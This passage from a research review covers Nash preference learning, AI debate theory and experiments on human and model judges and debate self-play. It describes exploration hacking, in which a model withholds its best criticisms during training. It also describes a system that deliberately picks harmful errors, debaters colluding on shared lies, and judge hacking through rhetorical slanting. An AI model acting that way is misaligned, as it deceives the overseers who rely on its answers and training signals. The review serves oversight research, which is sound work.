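An ordinary reward model can't represent such a cycle, because it gives each answer a single score, and three scores can't each be higher than the next in a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three groups of people each have one strong preference and don't care about the other pairs, which again produces a cycle. If one group makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each, one answer scores slightly higher than the rest, and a policy that maximises the score gives only that answer. A tiny shift in the population can make the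 policy switch to a different answer. The equilibrium mixture changes only slightly, to 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%.

A mixture is a reasonable outcome when people differ in taste, but a poor one when the question has a correct answer. If A is true in the 60% example, the equilibrium policy gives a false answer two-thirds of the time even though training worked as intended, because reaching equilibrium doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

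### Making preferences into a game

Munos and colleagues treat the comparison itself as the game. Two policies each write an answer to the same request, and a preference model reads both and estimates the probability *P* that a person would prefer the first. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

*π*\* = arg max over *π* of (min over *π*′ of *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′))

where *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′) is the chance that an answer from *π* beats one from *π*′. This is the minimax problem from board games, with whole answers as the moves.

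Their algorithm, Nash-MD, also keeps the policy close to a reference policy *μ*, usually the model before this training. Each update has two steps:

1. Blend the current policy *π* with the reference. The blend *m* gives answer *y* a probability proportional to *π*(*y*)^(1 − *ητ*) · *μ*(*y*)^(*ητ*). Here *η* is the size of the update and *τ* is the strength of the pull towards the reference.
2. Make an answer more likely if it tends to beat the blend. Its new probability is proportional to *m*(*y*) · e^(*η* · *P*(*y* ≻ *m*)).

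The three-answer game shows why the blend is useful. Suppose a policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each, and that training uses step 2 alone, with the policy as its own opponent. A wins 50% of the time, B 47.5% and C 52.5%. With *η* = 1, the probabilities become about 50.0%, 24.4% and 25.6%. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer. Once C is common, B begins to gain, and then A, so the policy circles the equal mixture. The pull towards a fixed reference shrinks the circles until the policy settles.

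With the pull included, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as the common target of the algorithms in this family. Munos and colleagues proved that Nash-MD's latest policy converges to it, not just the average of its policies. After *T* updates, the latest policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(*τ*²(*T* + 1)). If *τ* is 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, but a language model can only approximate the update.

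The *duality gap* of a policy is the best opponent's win rate against it minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. It measures how far the policy is from the equilibrium of the original game, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses it to compare algorithms. A policy that always answers A has a gap of 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. For a language model, finding the best opponent is hard, as KataGo's record shows.

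Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries of online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A version trained against itself mixed with a little of the fixed starting model beat plain self-play 59.2% of the time. Plain self-play beat a version trained only against the starting model 78.9% of the time. The team cautions against using the comparison with ordinary reward-model training to rank the two approaches, because they learned from different models of human preference. The results also contain a small cycle, though the margins are small enough that it may be due to chance: the reward-trained model beat plain self-play 51.1% of the time, plain self-play beat an averaged policy 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time.

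### One player is enough

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a developer can solve a game between two policies by training a single model against itself, rather than training two models. If both players start out identical, then by symmetry they face the same problem, make the same update and stay identical.

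In Swamy and colleagues' method, the model produces several attempts at the same task, a judge compares every pair, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an attempt that beats two of three others receives 0.67. The guarantee again applies to the average of all the policies over training. They tested the method on simulated movement tasks, not on language. When they built a cycle into the preferences, their method found the mixture, while training with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour.

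Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a related method for language models, called SPPO. In each round:

1. The current model *π*ₜ writes several answers to each request.
2. A small preference model estimates how often each answer *y* would beat the current model's answers in general, *P*(*y* ≻ *π*ₜ).
3. Training adjusts the new model *π* to reduce the loss

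 (log(*π*(*y*)/*π*ₜ(*y*)) − *η*(*P*(*y* ≻ *π*ₜ) − ½))²

An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability. With *η* = 1, an answer that wins 60% of the time should become e^0.1 times as likely, an increase of about 10.5%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes SPPO as Nash learning in which the reference policy is the model itself, so the model is not kept close to a fixed starting point.

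Wu and colleagues used SPPO with 60,000 requests and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%, on a benchmark that adjusts for answer length. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the size of SPPO's updates. SPPO uses the preference model's margins unadjusted, even though they are poorly calibrated. S-SPPO adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are.

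SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) sounds similar, but it trains the model to match human-written answers. As Wu and colleagues describe it, each round labels the model's own answers as losers and the human-written ones as winners, without a judge comparing them, and then trains the model to favour the winners. The opponent is an earlier version of the model, and once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, it has nothing left to learn. SPPO can go beyond its examples, towards whatever answers the preference model ranks higher.

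None of these methods helps the judge. The preference model compares two finished answers, and nobody points out flaws in either. Munos and colleagues suggest that working directly with preferences might avoid some reward hacking, but the equilibrium still reflects any bias in the preference model.

### Debate as a repeated game

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, asked whether two debaters who play repeatedly, with arguments as their moves, would approach equilibrium. They used *regret*, which is the reward a player would have earned by always using the single strategy that turned out best, minus the reward it actually earned. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player who loses 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors by playing rock against paper has a regret of 100, because scissors would have won every round.

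With a *no-regret* method, a player's regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players in a zero-sum game use such methods, neither could have done much better against the other's average play. Their average play therefore approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own play.

With statements 1,000 bits long, the number of possible arguments, *N*, is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many for any method to try. Chen and colleagues assume that the debaters have an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A capable language model might approximate this oracle.

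A perfect oracle of this kind isn't enough. An earlier theorem shows that an efficient method relying on it can still have regret of order √*N*. An oracle does work if it adds random noise to the value of every option before picking the best, which makes the player harder to anticipate. Total regret over *T* rounds then grows only as √(*T* ln *N*). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements and a million debates, the average regret is about 0.03 per debate, ignoring a constant factor.

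The team also tested noise in real debates, in which two copies of GPT-3.5 argued over 100 reading questions from QuALITY while a third copy judged without seeing the text. The debaters saw the judge's probabilities after each round. Adding noise to those probabilities and some randomness to the debaters' wording made correct verdicts more common (*p* = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the team tried several variants. Since nobody trained the debaters, the experiment also can't show whether training approaches equilibrium.

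The theorem also depends on the oracle finding the best reply, which training a neural network does not reliably do. For example, KataGo left rings of stones unguarded.

### The safety case for debate

The argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for trusting a system trained by debate, its *safety case*, depends on four claims, which UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, lists in its research agenda:

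1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the players play well.
3. The system will behave similarly once people are using it.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Most theoretical work on debate concerns the second claim. To support the first, a developer needs some reason to think that the players are near an equilibrium when training stops improving them. Standard learning theory gives such a reason for *convex* problems, where a learner that can't improve by small steps has found the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so it can stop improving before it reaches the best solution.

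A capable model might also get stuck deliberately. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a model could avoid becoming a sharper critic by never making its best criticisms.

The institute suggests testing whether a debater is holding back by freezing it, continuing to train the other debater against it, and seeing whether it starts to lose. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo this way, and KataGo would have failed the test even though it wasn't holding back. A large drop would therefore reveal a weakness but not its cause, and a small one might only mean that the attacker hadn't trained for long enough.

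The fourth claim is difficult even if theory guarantees that a system is right in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases. If *ε* is 1%, the system gives about 100 wrong answers in 10,000. Random errors may do little damage, but a system that could choose its errors might make the ones that matter most. The institute suggests basing decisions on an average over many outputs, so that no single answer is decisive. For the third claim, it proposes continuing to train the system while it is in use, though it doesn't expect this to produce perfect honesty.

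### Learning what the judge accepts

Chen and colleagues assume that debaters can look up the best reply. In practice, debaters have to learn from verdicts which arguments a judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In each round, a question arrives, the proposer answers yes or no, both sides argue, and the judge rules. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the true answer. A mistake is a round in which the proposer's answer is false. When the judge makes no errors, the proposer always has an argument for the true answer that no critic can overturn, but it may not know which argument that is.

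An example with a single question and two possible arguments shows how much depends on the critic's goal. If the proposer uses the sound argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the critic says. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge believes the critic. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

Suppose the critic always agrees. One time in four, the proposer starts with the false answer and the unsound argument. The judge then accepts, and the proposer repeats the mistake forever. If the critic always objects instead, the proposer is forced to abandon bad combinations and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

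The agreeable critic is as good as any other when critics are judged by their worst-case losses, a common standard. In the worst case, the proposer always has an unanswerable argument and every critic loses every round, so this standard gives the critic no reason to object. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that the critic could have avoided, and call this number the critic's regret. The proposer's regret is its number of losses. They prove that the total number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. This holds because the proposer's answer is true whenever its argument is unanswerable, and in every other round one side loses a debate it could have won.

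The new standard still doesn't guarantee learning. In the next example, the judge announces the true answer to one special question whatever anyone argues, so a single round reveals it. There are also infinitely many other questions, all with the answer "no". On each of those, a determined critic wins unless the proposer guesses which of two arguments the judge will accept, so the proposer can expect to lose half of these debates whatever it does.

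This sets its worst-case regret at half of all rounds. A proposer who forever answers the special question at random also loses half the time, so it meets the standard. If the special question keeps coming up, this proposer is wrong in half the rounds. Debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes remember the first verdict, so they are wrong at most once.

Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case in which opposed debaters can't learn, but the proof shows only that the worst-case regret standard permits a foolish strategy. The standard doesn't require that strategy, because an opposed proposer who remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably avoid the foolish strategy, since the false answer to the special question loses every time.

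It is also unclear how to train debaters to cooperate, which here means minimising the number of false answers. Nobody can reward that directly when the true answers are hidden. Rewarding both debaters whenever the judge accepts the proposer's answer would encourage the shared lies that Irving and colleagues warned about.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Lechner and colleagues' other main result concerns a judge who gives the wrong verdict in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, *k* wrong labels lead to roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow as *d* × *k*. Here *d* is the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when the judge is always right, which measures how hard the judge's standards are to learn.

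Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and there are 40 possible arguments. If the true answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", exactly one of them convinces the judge, and the debaters don't know which. Each debater can test one argument per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make at most 10 mistakes, and *d* is 10.

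If the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument up to five times, the debaters have to test every argument six times to be certain, which takes 120 rounds and can involve up to 60 mistakes. Cleverer strategies can avoid some of these, but Lechner and colleagues prove that the number still grows in proportion to *d* × *k* under any strategy. A "no" may mean that the answer is "no", that nobody has found the right argument, or that the judge has misjudged it.

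In another example, misjudged rounds make the verdicts uninformative. Each question has four possible pairs of arguments, and one unknown pair leads the judge to the wrong answer. Debaters who argue at random get the right verdict three-quarters of the time, so they can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes in total. If the judge also errs in a third of rounds whatever the debaters say, the verdict is right in ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of all rounds. The verdict is then no better than a coin toss, so the debaters continue to be wrong half the time indefinitely.

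These are worst-case results for judges designed to be difficult. Before self-play starts, a language model can already predict fairly well which arguments people accept, and most judging errors won't fall exactly where they do the most harm, but some will. A judge who keeps rejecting a correct but unfamiliar argument behaves much like the judge in the 40-argument example, and debaters who learn from those verdicts may stop making the argument before the judge ever accepts it.

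## How often do judges side with the truth?

In experiments where the debaters were not trained on the judges' verdicts, people choosing between a true and a false answer were right between about half the time, which is chance, and 84% of the time. The experiments differed in what the judges already believed, what they could check and how plausible the false answer was. The results are evidence about whether a debate helps a judge, but not about how training would change the debaters.

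### Debates about a story

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used the reading test QuALITY, whose stories run to about 5,000 words. They paid writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, each in up to 500 characters with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the answers. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments did not help.

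The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The team picked the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

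In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the judge never saw the story but could question the debaters. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who had put 80% on the true answer would score about −0.32 before the deduction, and one more round would improve the score only if it raised that probability above about 83%.

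Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer. The consultancy sessions were also longer. In 46% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, after a single round or just after switching sides. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes. The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled, because the team started collecting debates in February and developed the consultancy condition only in June. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or at deceiving for having an opponent to make a difference.

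Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. He also reports that the judge became better at finding the truth as debaters became better at winning, but worse as consultants did. Michael points out that this comparison of trends has a weakness, because the model that served as judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants were defending a false answer, so such a judge could hardly do better than chance.

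### Why a hidden text matters

In these last two studies, the debaters had read something that the judge had not, which researchers call *information asymmetry*. A quotation that the judge knows to be genuine supplies a piece of the missing text, and two debaters with opposite interests will look for the pieces that matter most. The debate is then partly a search for evidence. The debates in Michael and colleagues' study used only 61% as much quoted text as the consultancies, so the amount of evidence does not explain debate's advantage. But quotations also helped the workers in Parrish and colleagues' study, while arguments alone did not.

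A supervisor of advanced AI may face a different difficulty, like that of someone who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether a step is valid. Quotations won't settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues included questions of this kind in their 2024 study, with weaker language models as judges. On science and general knowledge tests with no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. One suggested reason is that developers train models to answer questions directly, so the models are unfamiliar with judging debates.

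### Judges with beliefs of their own

Fiction also gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But people who supervise AI will often have opinions about the subject and the AI.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied the role of judges' own opinions by having judges with either mainstream or sceptical views assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate outperformed consultancy in that study too, according to Carro and colleagues, who used a similar design. The most accurate judges in the Rahman study were language models instructed to take on a person's background and views.

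In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people's beliefs about the AI. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, and the model's own answer was right for three of them. Participants guessed first, then questioned the model freely and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

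After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, though the two groups' improvement over their first guesses did not differ significantly. Reading both arguments made people follow the model less readily, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, which is when oversight is most needed. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and some of the benefit may come from trusting the model less whether or not it was right. The probabilities these people gave were also further from the truth on average. In a second study, people who checked a model's long answers by searching online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

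### Before and after a debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in all. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets and the 3D printing of organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s on supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. The debater defending the false statement also had to claim that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

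Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, with no verified quotations, so when the honest debater cited Concorde, the judge had to decide whether to believe it. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate. About half began with the false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

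| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

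Here *p* is the chance of a result at least this strong if the debate or consultancy had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Only the second row has a *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 92 people in that row, 19 changed from the false statement to the true one and 4 changed the other way. Consultancy barely changed accuracy but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

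The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The 92 people in the second row happened to start well below everyone else, which left them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, which could easily be chance with groups this small.

The people in the last two rows also read a debate alone before discussing it, so their results provide a check. The three groups together include 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 83 who changed their minds, 58 moved to the truth. The gain is smaller, but it rests on many more judgments. About four in ten judges were still wrong about facts that anyone could look up, even after an honest debater had made its case.

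In the group of 92, accuracy rose most among people who began with the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the others, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself. The third row shows whether a debate on one question helps with another. Accuracy there was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Those who reported at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

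### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a bias most people share could let a dishonest debater win repeatedly, and they suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The groups existed only in the analysis, and their members never met. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028), but the two ways of voting differed by only two groups out of 72.

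Majority voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If three people judge independently and each is right 48.5% of the time, their majority is right about 48% of the time. If each is right 58.6% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. A jury therefore helps when a debate has already moved most people to the correct side.

Discussing the debate did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Some discussed it in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Others discussed it with two AI models, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

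Panels of three copies of one model fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy when they had to agree on a verdict. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they held a discussion without having to agree. The judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury withstand the claims most likely to mislead it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims the jury would misjudge.

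### Model judges

The title of the October study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, overstates its results. Five commercial models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068), and the other three did not change significantly. One small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

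The commercial models already answered most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. To imitate people's lack of knowledge, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about as large as the average gain among people. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

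It is unclear how closely a planted belief resembles a real one. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

### Four ways to slant an argument

Liu and colleagues, also in October 2026, asked whether a debater could win more often by changing only its style. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. Each debater made three speeches and could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose which suspect they thought was guilty.

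In four of the 68 debates, both sides argued plainly. In the other 64, one side used one of four styles:

- *Anchoring*, which keeps tying later arguments back to the facts presented at the start.
- *Fallacies*, which rely on a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- *Jargon*, which uses legal or forensic terms to sound more authoritative.
- *Verbosity*, which makes the same case at greater length.

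When the first speaker used one of these styles, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards whichever side slanted its argument (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people judged each style, and there is no evidence here that one style works better than another.

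In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker. Slanting therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a good deal but not the first, though only 72 people judged a plain debate.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models judged each slanted debate, and the team kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a debater could gain by making several attempts and keeping one that worked on a model judge than to the average effect of writing at length or using jargon. A debater in training makes far more attempts, often with a model as judge, so it matters that the selected arguments also worked on people.

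Judges named the true culprit only about half the time, in both plain and slanted debates. Each style appeared equally often on both sides, so there was no reason to expect slanting to change overall accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence in the top two points of a seven-point scale were still right less than half the time. The 88 people who correctly identified the slanted side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

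Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier.

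### How both October studies can be right

Carro and colleagues found that debates move judges towards the truth, while Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric moves judges towards whoever uses it. These findings are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answer before and after a debate, without varying the debaters' style. Liu and colleagues did vary the style, but they didn't measure how judges would have answered without a debate, so their results can't show whether the debates helped.

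The questions also differed in how much they favored the truthful debater. A debater who has to deny that supersonic airliners ever flew is in trouble once the opponent names one. In a mystery, a debater who accuses the wrong suspect can cite real clues that the writer planted to mislead readers. Final accuracy was higher on the first kind of question, at 58.6% across Carro and colleagues' three groups, but not far above the half that Liu and colleagues found on the second.

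With an advantage that small, the two effects are about equally large. If the 8.6-point shift applied to Carro and colleagues' questions and only the false side slanted its argument, accuracy would fall from 58.6% to 50%. The shift and the accuracy come from different tasks, so this only illustrates how a real benefit from debate could disappear if the false side were better at rhetoric.

### Letting the debaters agree

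A debater with an assigned side has to keep arguing even after hearing a convincing objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested a format without this rule. Two models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and decides.

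The argument for this format starts from a judge who cannot follow the reasoning at all. A debate leaves this judge with two answers, and if one of them is right, guessing will pick it 50% of the time. If the models can change their answers, and they switch to the right answer more often than to the wrong one, they will usually agree on the right answer. The judge then only has to accept it.

Jiang and colleagues used hard multiple-choice questions from three tests and kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In another condition, the judge read five turns from each model, written without access to the other model's turns. The table gives accuracy for each pair of models.

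| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two models' answers. The comparison with separate advisers is the clearest evidence that the adversarial format can itself lower accuracy, because the judge read opposing cases from the same two models in both conditions. Making the models argue with each other lowered accuracy by almost eight points on average, with the largest loss on the hardest of the three tests. But debate did slightly better than separate advice in four of the twelve combinations of test, judge and models.

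The advantage of Disagreement Resolution is less certain. With the first pair of models, it did worse than separate advisers. With stronger judges, it also scored about three points lower than debate, probably because those judges could learn something from opposing arguments.

The judge had almost nothing to decide under the new format, because the models agreed in about 98% of cases. In a further check, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. On average, a judge who always followed the better model would have done slightly better.

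Jiang and colleagues assume both models are honestly trying to find the truth. Debate is meant for cases where a supervisor can't assume this. If two models agreed on a false answer, whether by mistake or on purpose, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would accept that one too.

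## What happens when models are trained by debate self-play?

In self-play training, the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, unlike the debaters in the experiments on judging. Only a handful of teams have published experiments with this kind of training. The earlier experiments measured whether better debaters made the judge more accurate, while the main ones of 2026 measured whether the model's own answers improved.

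### Debaters that learned to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result. The researchers used the hard questions from QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

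The judge was GPT-4-Turbo with extra training on human verdicts from earlier debate studies. Without that training it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants were defending a false answer. The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then learned from its own debates:

1. The model argues both sides of a question, and the researchers pick one side as the target.
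2. Whenever the target speaks, the model writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. Two turns give three pairs of alternatives, one at the first turn and one in each continuation.
3. The judge reads every finished debate and gives the probability that the target's answer is right. A speech's reward *r* is the average of these probabilities over the debates that continue from it.
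4. Training makes the better speech in each pair more likely.

The last step uses a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of outputs. Ordinary DPO records only which output won. Arnesen and colleagues turned the two rewards into a target probability that the first speech is better:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the first speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the second to 50%, *P* is about 80%. If the confidences are 52% and 50%, *P* is 53.5%, so a near tie hardly changes the model. Another setting controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With the value they used, a target of 80% means raising the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's to about 16 times its starting value (ignoring a small extra term in the formula).

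Two rounds of this produced about 15,000 pairs. The debater's estimated win rate against an average saved version rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the untrained ones. Nobody had rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy or trained the judge on their debates. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate with them.

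An earlier attempt at Anthropic did not find this link. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to give one speech for each answer, again about stories hidden from the judge. He also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But more skilful debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, so the gain probably came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. He also found that accuracy depended heavily on which debater was stronger, which is a practical reason to match a model against itself.

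### More quotation, little rebuttal

The trained debaters in the 2024 study quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. The consultants' quoting fell by 70%, though this trend was barely significant, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98 across training). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants. Apparently, the consultants had learned some habits that worked specifically on the original judge, a mild form of judge hacking, while the debaters had learned arguments that worked more generally.

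Two further comparisons help explain debate's advantage. In one, the judge separately assessed a consultant arguing for each answer, and the researchers averaged the results. In the other, the judge read both consultants' speeches together.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, assessed separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
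| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore came from the judge reading a case for each answer. The other two may come from training against an opponent. They probably don't come from rebuttals, because the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. The speeches in this experiment seem to have helped mainly by supplying evidence from the hidden story, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to matter most.

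The researchers also assigned the sides, so the model could not learn which answer to give. A more accurate judge is a better source of reward, but the study could not show whether training on that reward produces better answers.

### One model as solver and critic

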